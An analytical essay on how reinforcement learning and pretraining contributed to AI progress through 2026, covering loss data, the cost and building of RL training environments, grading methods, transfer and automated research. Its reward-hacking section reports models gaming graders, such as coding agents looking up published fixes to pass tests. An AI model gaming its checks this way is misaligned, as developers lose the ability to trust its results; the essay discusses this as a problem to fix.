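Distillation can take far less compute than RL. The Qwen3 Technical Report gives a score of 67.6% on AIME after 17,920 GPU-hours of RL, and 74.4% after 1,800 GPU-hours of distillation. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with RL, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher in 7 to 10 times fewer updates and with 50 to 100 times less compute than RL had taken. The teacher can also grade unfinished attempts, which removes much of the wait for attempts to finish.

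But the comparison leaves out the RL that produced the teacher. Once some model has a skill, copying it through distillation takes little compute, but *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a developer at the frontier may have no stronger model to copy from. It proposes having the model learn from its own judgement after reading the text that many environments return along with the score. When checked examples are scarce, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* using sparse rewards on models that can discover better behaviour, then passing that behaviour on through dense teaching. For forecasts, this means that distillation can speed up the spread of an ability much more than its first appearance.

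### Training on short tasks

The remedy that takes the least compute is to train on short tasks and hope that the skill carries over to long ones. It might, because a small gain in accuracy per step can let a model complete much longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row, while at 99.9% it has an even chance of completing 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* makes this argument and adds that models given a longer version of a simple task tend to fail because of mistakes in execution, which training on short tasks might eliminate.

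Its experiments gave the models the plan and the knowledge they needed, so they tested only whether a model could carry out a long plan, not whether it could make one. *The Scale Problem in AI* describes the favourable case, a train journey, which takes hours but consists of short events that a traveller can understand separately. A research project is harder to divide this way because a poor choice in the first week may not show until the third month.

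The RL experiments on combining skills also only partly support the hope that training on short tasks will carry over to long ones. Training on pairs of linked problems helped with chains of three, but training on separate skills often failed to teach a model to combine them. Short tasks probably need to contain some of the structure of the long ones.

### Few bits, aimed at the right target

On the information argument alone, progress should have slowed as tasks grew longer. In a 2026 essay competition, *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, Patel himself asked why it hadn't. Goedecke answered in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* that efficiency gains and other model improvements had made up for the longer tasks.

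A deeper reply is that the bits aren't interchangeable. Pretraining teaches a model to predict all of the text, including the exact wording of a hasty forum comment (Ord's own example of nearly worthless text). A reward measures success at the task itself. It is also based on the model's own attempts, so it helps correct the mistakes that this model makes, whereas a model that imitates an expert practises only in situations that experts get into.

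*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* supports this by comparing RL with fine-tuning a model to imitate its own successful attempts. Fine-tuning does worse in practice, even though it uses similar text and gets a signal from every token. If bits per token were what mattered, it should easily beat RL. Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with an artificial language.

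In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small a useful change to a model can be. They froze a 7-billion-parameter model and trained only 13 added numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Training these numbers with RL raised the model's score on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, while fine-tuning them on worked solutions raised it to only 83%. Their explanation is that a worked solution doesn't mark which of its features matter, so the model has to absorb the wording along with the method. In RL, the features that lead to success recur across rewarded attempts, and the irrelevant ones cancel out.

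On six harder sets of mathematics problems, training 196 numbers produced 87% of the gain from training the whole model. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that this family of models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. A 26-byte change can hardly contain a method for doing arithmetic, so it must improve how the model uses methods it already has.

The essay defending RL also accepts that RL provides few bits of information, and that it works when the desired behaviour is only a small change from what the base model does. Learning a language from scratch through RL would take far too many bits. This is compatible with Ord's explanation for RL's success, which is that RL makes models very good at the particular things companies train them on, while pretraining improved thousands of skills that nobody had chosen.

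The bit counts are therefore a poor guide to how quickly a model will improve at a task it can already sometimes do, and the measured returns to RL compute are a better guide. The bit counts matter more when a model has to learn many separate things from rewards. A few million bits could be enough if transformative AI needs a few widely useful habits on top of a strong base model. But if it needs thousands of skills that don't carry over to one another, developers will have to pay for separate rewards for each skill, and they will wait longest in fields where results come slowly.

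## What pretraining and reinforcement learning each contributed from 2024 to 2026

Until late 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess how much RL had added to the models people use, because the leading companies kept their pretraining results secret. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5, and on 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied with a loss curve for Claude.

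In a debate about how companies might pace AI development, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed loss as a common measure of progress that could inform shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that loss doesn't depend on RL, so a limit on loss alone would miss whatever RL adds. To show how much RL can add, he compared models with almost equal pretraining loss.

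### Equal loss, unequal ability

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code held out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The typical probability assigned to the right token, $e^{-\text{loss}}$, therefore rose from 37% to 40%.

Kaplan measured ability with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI scales the public version so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

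The table shows both versions next to the losses. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's scores, and *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists each model's loss. The public scores and their margins of error come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is a common name for the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Public index (range) |
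|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 (118–131) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 (140–144) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 (144–149) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 (131–139) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134 (129–139) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 142 (138–143) |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss changed by only 0.002, while the score on Anthropic's index rose by 22 points. By comparison, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the loss fell by 0.08 and the score on the public index rose by about 7 points. Noise can't explain the jump to reasoning models, because the top of GPT-4o's range is 9 points below the bottom of o1's. The nearly identical losses also fit SemiAnalysis's report that OpenAI built all three models on the same base.

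GPT-4.5 had a better base model than GPT-4o or o3, and it scored 10 points above GPT-4o but 12 below o3. Better pretraining evidently helped, but what OpenAI did to GPT-4o's base model after pretraining to produce o3 helped about twice as much. According to Faisal, Kaplan concluded that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

The Claude models follow the same pattern with smaller gains, adding 10 points in eight months with hardly any change in loss. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared, not the loss values.

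### What else changed between GPT-4o and o3

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits RL with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. These figures don't allow a much more precise estimate, because the comparison holds the base model fixed but not the training that followed. OpenAI used more RL compute and presumably better RL methods and training problems, and it may also have changed the fine-tuning examples.

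The models also spent different amounts of time thinking. Epoch AI's scores for o1 and o3 come from their high reasoning settings, and the score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from a setting that allows up to 64,000 tokens of thinking. GPT-4o answers without a long chain of thought. Loss doesn't measure this difference either, because a chain of thought doesn't lower a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news's report on Pachocki's post.

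The 6.5-point gap between o1 and o3 is a little easier to interpret than the 15.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1. Both o1 and o3 reason at length, so the switch to long reasoning can't explain the gap between them, and o3 had about ten times as much RL compute. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 includes the effects of both the switch and the RL that made it useful. Dividing those 15.5 points between RL and thinking time may not make sense, because without RL the model would have wasted much of the extra time.

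A cleaner experiment would need a fourth model that combined GPT-4.5's base with o3's later training. If the two gains added up, it would score 127 + 10 + 22 = 159. If a better base makes RL more productive, as Shen and colleagues found in chess, it would score higher. Pretraining therefore deserves some of the credit for o3's gain because it made the RL work, even though o3 had the same pretraining as GPT-4o.

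### OpenAI's loss starts falling again

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. OpenAI's score on the public index rose from 126 to 152 over the same period.

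Then the loss began to fall more quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, or 7.1 times as fast. Their fit leaves out the most extreme point, OpenAI's unreleased internal model, so the break doesn't depend on it.

The change of direction is more certain than the exact ratio. The second line covers less than a year, and OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but doubtful.

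OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer fits 5% more text into each token, a model that predicts text exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91, because each token contains more to predict. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be a real improvement, and the flat stretch before 2026 would be less flat than it looks. The comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 is unaffected as long as they share a tokenizer.

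The sample is also all code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the unglamorous choices that still produce gains. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, its models would predict code better without necessarily predicting everything else better.

Even so, pretraining had probably not run out of room. OpenAI had already reached a lower loss than GPT-4o's with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. By Mowshowitz's reading, GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so the part of the 2026 decline that ended at GPT-5.5 only brought OpenAI's main line of models to a level the company had reached before. The larger part of the decline, from about 0.88 to below 0.8, was new.

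### Three explanations for the break

OpenAI may have found better training methods, had help from AI in finding them, or finished several years of delayed work all at once. These explanations overlap, since the first describes what changed and the other two would explain why it changed in 2026.

Anthropic's figures are evidence that recent gains came from better methods. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, according to Faisal's account of Kaplan's post. That is less than five times GPT-4's $2 \times 10^{25}$. If training compute had tripled each year for three years after GPT-4, it would have reached $5.4 \times 10^{26}$. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years and that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too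 high.

But algorithmic progress includes better RL as well as better pretraining, so Kaplan's statement doesn't show how much each contributed. It is also about Anthropic, and OpenAI's loss could have fallen partly because of larger runs. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOP on the x-axis, which would show how much of the fall came from compute. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and companies need a lot of it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

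The explanation with the largest consequences for forecasts is that AI systems had started to speed up the research. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one AI brought to mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. However, the timing makes this a weaker explanation for the first drop in 2026. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, uses outside estimates to put the largest training runs at three to four months. A model released in March 2026 would therefore have started training by about the end of 2025, and its developers would have settled on most of their methods before that. Any AI help would have had to come from the weaker models of 2025. AI help could have mattered more for GPT-6.2, which followed five or six months later.

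gw prefers the third explanation and criticizes METR's analysis for leaving it out. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described the model known as Spud, which appeared around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Once the company had fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply those two years of ordinary human research and also make use of computing power that it had been unable to put into pretraining.

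The loss figures fit this account fairly well. Loss fell by an average of 0.04 a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the model OpenAI had by November 2026, which had a loss of about 0.76. That is only about twice the rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted for the years before the break, and half the 0.08 decline between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Epoch AI dates a year apart. Over the whole period, the decline in 2026 looks more like OpenAI catching up than like a pace it had never come close to.

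An average can't show that delayed work caused the decline, and gw doesn't claim to be certain, only that this explanation is the null hypothesis to beat. Further data should help test it. OpenAI can clear a backlog only once, so if gw is right, the decline should soon slow. If AI help is the main cause, the decline should continue or steepen as the models improve.

### Why capability scores show no matching break

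OpenAI's capability scores sped up at a different time from its base models, which may have begun improving seven times faster. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its public index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. The blogger nostalgebraist, writing in late 2026 on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page of short posts begun in 2024), attributes that change to OpenAI's models alone and says their progress has been roughly linear since.

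Nobody knows how many index points a given fall in loss should add. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the public score rose by 7 points as the loss fell by 0.08. At that rate, a fall of 0.156 a year would add about 14 points a year. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the score rose by 9 points as the loss fell by 0.028. At that rate, the same yearly fall would add about 49 points a year.

OpenAI's actual pace between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 was 15 points a year, and almost none of that came from falling loss. At the lower exchange rate, pretraining could have replaced RL as the main source of gains in 2026 without visibly changing the overall pace. RL gains may well have slowed by then, since companies could no longer multiply RL compute cheaply. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the possibility means that steady growth in the capability score doesn't rule out large changes in how much pretraining and RL each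 contribute.

The index may also be poor at showing breaks. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) suggests that it could be biased towards straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to what models can already do. Its error bars are also wide. At the higher exchange rate, though, even a noisy index probably wouldn't miss so large an acceleration for long. The missing break is therefore some evidence that lower loss on code adds less general ability than the comparison with GPT-4.5 suggests.

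Anthropic's capability scores began rising faster in late 2025, and METR estimated that their growth rate roughly doubled. Many people attributed this to coding agents helping Anthropic's researchers. nostalgebraist asks whether it was instead the same speed-up from large-scale RL that OpenAI had a year earlier. Each company's rate of progress doubled once, and in 2024 nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to help from agents.

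Epoch AI's scores give some reason to doubt that OpenAI's and Anthropic's speed-ups were the same. From June 2024 to August 2025, before its own speed-up, Anthropic went from 130 to 144, or about 12 points a year. That was close to OpenAI's 15 points a year, so Anthropic had little left to catch up on. The later trend in METR's chart is about 29 points a year on Anthropic's version of the index, nearly twice OpenAI's pace after its speed-up. RL arriving late could explain part of this difference, but probably not all of it.

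METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused Anthropic's acceleration. dprkay still thinks there could have been a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at about 1.6 times the earlier rate rather than twice that rate. Hiring and the share of training compute that goes to RL may also have contributed. The number of researchers may be growing by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. If the RL share is already as high as dprkay believes, Anthropic can't double it again.

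### Forecasting with both

Pretraining loss barely improved in the three years to 2025, so a forecaster who tracked only that measure would have missed most of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. A forecaster who assumed, as Ord had, that pretraining had stalled would have underestimated its contribution in 2026. RL is also more effective on better base models, so a forecast that scales up RL on a fixed base will tend to understate their combined effect.

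The cause of the 2026 break greatly affects the projected dates. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" once losses reach 0.68 to 0.70, although it isn't clear that "transformative" here means a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. At a decline of 0.156 a year, losses would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five to six months. If OpenAI used up its backlog and the decline then returned to 0.022 a year, the same drop would take roughly three years.

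Reaching a loss of 0.70 would still leave a forecaster uncertain about what the model could do. GPT-4o and o3 had practically the same loss but scored 22 points apart, so anyone predicting what the next base model will do also has to estimate how much RL will add.

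## Which tasks can be trained on and how far the skill carries over

How much RL adds to a base model depends partly on what the model can practise. Developers can use RL only on work that someone has turned into scored tasks. Reaching transformative AI through RL on checkable tasks therefore requires either a huge supply of such tasks or skills that carry over to work nobody has scored.

### From a real job to a training task

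An RL environment is a set of tasks, together with the tools the model may use and a grader that scores the model's work. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of Airbnb's website. The model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates by clicking and typing, and a program checks the answer. For coding, the environment is often a piece of software with a known bug, and the grader runs tests that the repaired version should pass. Most mathematics problems don't need tools, so a question and a checkable answer are enough.

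Office work takes much more preparation. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, who runs the training-data company Mercor, explains how it built a legal environment:

1. Lawyers from leading firms write a scenario based on a real project.
2. They outline the emails, messages and documents that such a project would produce, and language models help to fill them in.
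3. Mercor loads these files into copies of ordinary office software.
4. The lawyers set a task, such as comparing the most that two companies could owe under a law on oil.
5. They write marking criteria that describe a good answer.
6. A model attempts the task about ten times, and reviewers check that the scores match the quality of the answers.

Making training tasks can go wrong at every step. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many copied websites are too buggy to be useful because suppliers generate them carelessly with AI. Contractors may also hand in tasks that a language model wrote. If a model fails every attempt at a task, the task may be too hard for it or impossible. To find out which, the supplier has to pay another expert to try the task without seeing the solution.

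Several interviewees wanted tasks that a model completes in at least 2% to 3% of attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. Tasks become too easy as models improve, so developers have to keep buying harder ones.

Even a well-built environment can leave out much of the job. When Foody asks people how much of their work involves dealing with others, most say 60% to 70%. He guesses that about 1% of tests measure how well models deal with people.

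### What tasks cost and who supplies them

A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000, according to Barber and Denain. If it supports 300 tasks, that adds $1,000 to the cost of each. The tasks themselves usually cost $200 to $2,000 in early 2026. A few months later, Foody gave a range of $50 to $10,000. Ten hours of an expert's time on a task at $150 an hour already costs $1,500.

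The compute used to train on a task can cost more than the task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, or $480 per training run. Using the task in five runs costs $2,400. Buying a $200 task instead of a $2,000 one is therefore a bad bargain if the cheaper one has a broken grader. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic holds whenever attempts are long and developers reuse their tasks.

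SemiAnalysis counts more than 35 start-ups that build environments. Established data suppliers such as Mercor, Surge and Turing also sell them, and AI companies increasingly build their own. Mercor bought the environment builder Deeptune in July 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). According to a Chinese account of Mercor's finances (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*), its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million. About 91% came from developers of foundation models, and Mercor paid roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion.

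These sums are still small compared with spending on compute. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, while OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026. The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried more about maintaining quality while producing more tasks. One founder said that experts aren't especially hard to find, but that managing them and checking their work is hard. Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, equal to about 4,800 people working full time.

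Longer tasks will make this harder. Foody says companies mostly don't yet train agents on tasks of more than ten hours, but he expects them to shift to tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. At $150 an hour, having one expert solve a task to check that it is possible would cost $15,000 for a 100-hour task and $150,000 for a 1,000-hour one.

### How well different kinds of work can be graded

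More money can buy more tasks, but some work is hard to grade no matter how much is spent. The table lists types of work from easiest to hardest to grade.

| Type of grading | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact check** | A formal proof, a program's tests | The check may cover only part of what matters |
| **Measured result** | Running speed, prediction error, the length of wiring on a chip | The developer has to choose what to measure and how to weigh it |
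| **Written criteria applied by a model** | A legal memo, a slide deck, medical advice | The grader makes mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit them |
| **Outcome known after months** | A research direction, a business strategy | Results come too slowly and depend on much besides the decision |

One job can fall into several rows. Tests can show that a program works, for example, but many programs that pass are badly designed, and judging design takes written criteria or an experienced engineer.

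Measured results also involve judgement. Google used RL to train AlphaChip, a system that arranges the components of computer chips. As Patel and AJ describe it, the reward combined three quantities, roughly in the form

$$R = -(\text{wire length} + a \times \text{congestion} + b \times \text{density})$$

A computer can calculate all three, but the engineers needed extensive experiments to choose the weights $a$ and $b$. The system later shortened the wiring of one of Google's AI chips by 6.2%.

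Outside computing, most work doesn't have a good public test. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to official descriptions of American jobs and found that they covered 924 of 18,797 listed work tasks, or about 5%. In computing and mathematics, 29 of 36 occupations had at least one task with five or more test prompts, compared with 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. The map leaves out private tests and those that models have already mastered, so it understates what companies can train on. Still, it suggests forecasts based on benchmarks mostly describe a small and unusual part of the economy.

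### When a model does the marking

To grade a legal memo, a developer gives a language model the memo and an expert's criteria. The grader checks whether the memo meets each criterion, and the reward might be the share it meets. A memo that meets seven of ten equally weighted criteria would score 0.7. The expert writes the criteria once, and the grader can apply them to thousands of attempts.

Reinforcement learning has already worked outside mathematics and code. According to Patel and AJ, OpenAI trained Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on a mix of tasks with known answers and tasks that a model graded. OpenAI also had more than 260 physicians write the grading criteria for a set of medical questions.

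Foody thinks models can't yet write such criteria for themselves. He says a model that tried to list its own mistakes might get half of them right, which would be too noisy for training to work. He sells human expertise, so he has a reason to stress this, but the problem is real for the most capable models because no stronger model exists to grade them.

A grader's errors do the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also a fraction $f$ of wrong ones. If the model is right with probability $p$, the share of rewarded attempts that are actually wrong is

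$$\frac{(1-p)f}{p + (1-p)f}$$

If the grader accepts 5% of wrong attempts ($f = 5\%$) and the model is right half the time, about 5% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. If the model is right only 2% of the time, 71% are wrong. A grader that works well on moderately difficult problems can therefore reward mostly wrong attempts on problems at the edge of a model's ability, where there is the most to learn.

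If the grader accepts wrong answers at random, the effects partly cancel out over many attempts. But if the accepted wrong answers share a feature, such as a confident tone or a trick that fools the test, RL will make that feature more common.

### Reward hacking

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. Patel and AJ describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by flipping the block upside down instead of stacking it.

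The robot's designers could correct the measurement once they saw the trick. A language model can take far more kinds of action, so its loopholes are harder to anticipate. In coding tasks, models have looked up a published solution or read later versions of the software that already contained the fix. One supplier told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to make a task secure against such shortcuts.

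Reward hacking limits how much RL compute is useful. If the easiest way to score higher is to exploit the grader, more training produces more exploitation, and rising reward no longer measures rising ability. Developers can repair the environment and restart training, but that takes skilled people, whose number doesn't grow with the number of chips. Anthropic greatly reduced reward hacking in Claude 4 by improving its environments, clarifying its rewards and monitoring training. Barber and Denain's interviewees agreed that models had improved over the previous year, but still named reward hacking as their main concern about quality.

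### What the mathematical proofs show

Formal proof has almost none of these problems, because a proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof, even when correct ones are rare. This may be one reason mathematics has become the strongest example of RL-trained models doing well in a field where answers can be checked.

AI's impact on mathematics grew suddenly. In *The Future of Mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Jeremy Avigad recalls saying in talks as late as January that AI had not had a substantial impact on his subject. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Solving maths won't solve intelligence* (Kucharski) quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers as saying he would have recommended the resulting paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation".

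OpenAI published ten further proofs in August, and in October its AI took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. By mid-November, there were hundreds of important results, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*.

These proofs show that RL-trained models can do more than repeat solutions people have already written down. They show less clearly how much RL contributed, because OpenAI's base models were also improving quickly in 2026, and its models generated more than 100 billion tokens on the way to a Millennium Prize solution. If they did so within the 88 hours, at 50 tokens a second each, about 6,300 copies must have been running at once. RL made that reasoning productive, but it might not have been enough with a weaker base model or a smaller inference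 budget.

Ord argues in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, published in August, that proving statements is only one part of mathematics and that finding good questions may be at least as important. There are more possible statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal than particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would never reach the interesting ones by going through them all. Mathematicians somehow find good questions while looking at only a tiny fraction of the bad ones.

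Ord sees very little evidence on whether AI can do the same. Nobody has a good benchmark for asking questions, so developers lack a verifiable reward for it. Models might still have learned the skill from pretraining on mathematical text or from learning to prove things. He considers inventing new fields even more important. The main ideas of curved and fractal geometry could have been explained to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years.

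Ord supports this by counting bits of information. A yes-or-no question contains every bit of the statement it asks about except one, the answer. This count shows how much information a good question can hold, but it is a poor measure of the work needed to answer it. The answer to the Navier–Stokes question was one bit, and mathematicians failed to find it for generations.

Dwarkesh Patel accepts that AI has progressed more at tasks such as finding counterexamples than at creating theories. But he replies to Ord that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem anyway, without needing to ask profound questions. That is good evidence that well-posed problems matter, but mathematicians had spent decades choosing and sharpening these problems. In a field without such a stock of problems, somebody still has to decide what is worth solving. Patel thinks AI research depends less on the skill of choosing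 problems than mathematics does.

### Whether skill carries over to work that is hard to score

If training models to prove theorems also made them better at choosing which questions to work on, developers wouldn't need a separate reward for that choice. This kind of transfer is much harder to demonstrate than transfer to new problems of the same type.

Foody describes one experiment on transfer between related tasks. Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an open Chinese model, on 1,800 professional tasks, using about $500,000 of compute. The model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. It also improved on GDPval, a test of work from many occupations, and on an older Mercor test that has no project files to search. Gains on some other benchmarks were very small.

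The experiment suggests that training on office work helps with other office work. It doesn't show that the skill carries over to work without clear criteria, because the other tests also have graders. Mercor sells the training tasks, and Foody gives no figures for the wider gains. A more informative experiment would train one model on tasks from two fields and another on tasks from twenty, with the same total number of tasks and the same compute, and test both in a field that neither had practised.

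Other evidence is mixed. Patel and AJ report that OpenAI's o3 became good at working out where a photograph was taken, though OpenAI hadn't explicitly trained it to do so. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, skill at combining functions carried over to a second task. But the largest gains from o1's RL were in fields with checkable answers. One supplier told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks transfer to other abilities less well than other tasks do, and demand for them may be shrinking. Mathematics, where the results have been most spectacular, may therefore be a poor guide to how far skills carry over.

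In November 2026, METR tested models on tasks that rely on judgement and are harder to score, alongside coding and optimisation (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In one judgement task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. On coding and optimisation, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

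This gap is large, but it doesn't imply that progress is slow, and METR found that models were improving on hard-to-score work too. *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) centres on this distinction between how well models perform and how fast they improve. It cites a test with more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, which compares models' scores with those of experts. If the trend since 2023 continues, models would match the experts in the first half of 2028. On a demanding set of legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November.

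Todd concludes that hard-to-verify work is only a couple of years behind, though he accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. His examples are good evidence that AI is improving at more than mathematics and code. They are weaker evidence of transfer, because better pretraining could explain some of the improvement, and direct training on legal tasks could explain much of the improvement in law. The philosophy scores are stronger evidence of transfer, since companies probably buy few philosophy tasks. But recognising a good argument is easier than producing one, and models that can score arguments fairly well may not be able to design a useful test.

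### Narrow peaks or general skill

One interpretation of this evidence is that pretraining gives a model broad but limited ability, and RL greatly improves it wherever developers have built good training tasks. On work less like those tasks, the model's ability drops back towards its pretrained level. This fits Ord's view that RL improves the particular things companies train on, and METR's contrast between coding and test design. If it is right, progress towards transformative AI depends on training models on the economy's important tasks one after another, or on better pretraining to improve ability on the tasks RL hasn't covered.

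The more optimistic interpretation is that reinforcement learning could generalize as pretraining did. Varied text gave GPT-3 abilities that nobody had trained directly, and enough varied environments might likewise teach a model to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes in any setting. The experiment that improved a model by changing only 13 numbers shows that a small change in how a model approaches problems can help it with many of them, at least in mathematics.

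The comparison has a weakness, because pretraining used trillions of tokens that people had already written for other reasons. By contrast, according to Foody, some leading companies buy 50,000 RL tasks a month from Mercor, or 600,000 a year, and people have to help make each one. RL may need far fewer examples, since it builds on what the model learned in pretraining, but nobody has measured how many environments would be enough.

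RL could cover many occupations even if the skills it taught in one carried over to no others. If each of the 923 American occupations needed 1,800 tasks, as many as in Mercor's experiment, the total would be about 1.7 million tasks. At $2,000 each, they would cost $3.3 billion, less than a fifth of what OpenAI is projected to spend on research compute in 2026. Buying them at 50,000 a month would take 33 months.

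This estimate is optimistic about quality, because 1,800 tasks brought the model to only 27% in corporate law, and many occupations include physical work or decisions whose results take months to appear. But it shows that a lack of transfer wouldn't necessarily delay transformative AI by decades. The delay depends heavily on how fast suppliers can produce sound tasks. Models already help to fill environments with realistic files. If they also learned to write reliable marking criteria for work beyond their ability, the 33 months could become much shorter. Foody says they can't do this yet, except in a few areas such as code and cybersecurity (where one model can attack while another defends).

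## The route through automated AI research

Training models for every occupation separately would take an enormous number of scored tasks. Automated AI research might avoid the need for most of them. Developers would use RL to make models good at one occupation, AI research, and those models would then find the methods needed to make AI good at the others. For example, they might find a reliable way for models to learn from experience after deployment, or a way to grade work that no program can score today.

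The argument rests on four premises:

1. Enough of AI research has checkable results for RL to teach it.
2. Skill at engineering extends to research judgement, or research can manage with little judgement.
3. Faster research brings faster progress, despite limited computing power.
4. The methods this research finds are enough to reach transformative AI.

The argument could be partly right. If models become excellent at engineering but are poor at judging ideas, progress could still speed up while people choose the direction. If faster research only refines current methods, companies will reach the limits of those methods sooner, but the methods may or may not be enough to produce transformative AI.

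### How much of AI research a program can check

Many results in AI research are numbers. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, points to training speed and the cost of each answer, which engineers can measure directly. Pretraining loss is another. A developer could therefore build an RL environment in which a model edits training code, a program uses the code to train a small network for an hour, and the reward depends on how far the loss falls.

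Anthropic gives each new model a similar test of making training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and the then-unreleased Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster in April 2026.

This kind of practice can take a lot of compute. If each practice run trains a small network on eight chips for an hour, 100,000 runs take 800,000 GPU-hours, about twice what Khatri and colleagues used for their whole study of RL scaling. Results from small experiments can also be misleading. A model rewarded for results after 4,000 GPU-hours would have learned to reject the longer attempts that eventually worked better in that study. Checking the model's choices at full scale could take months.

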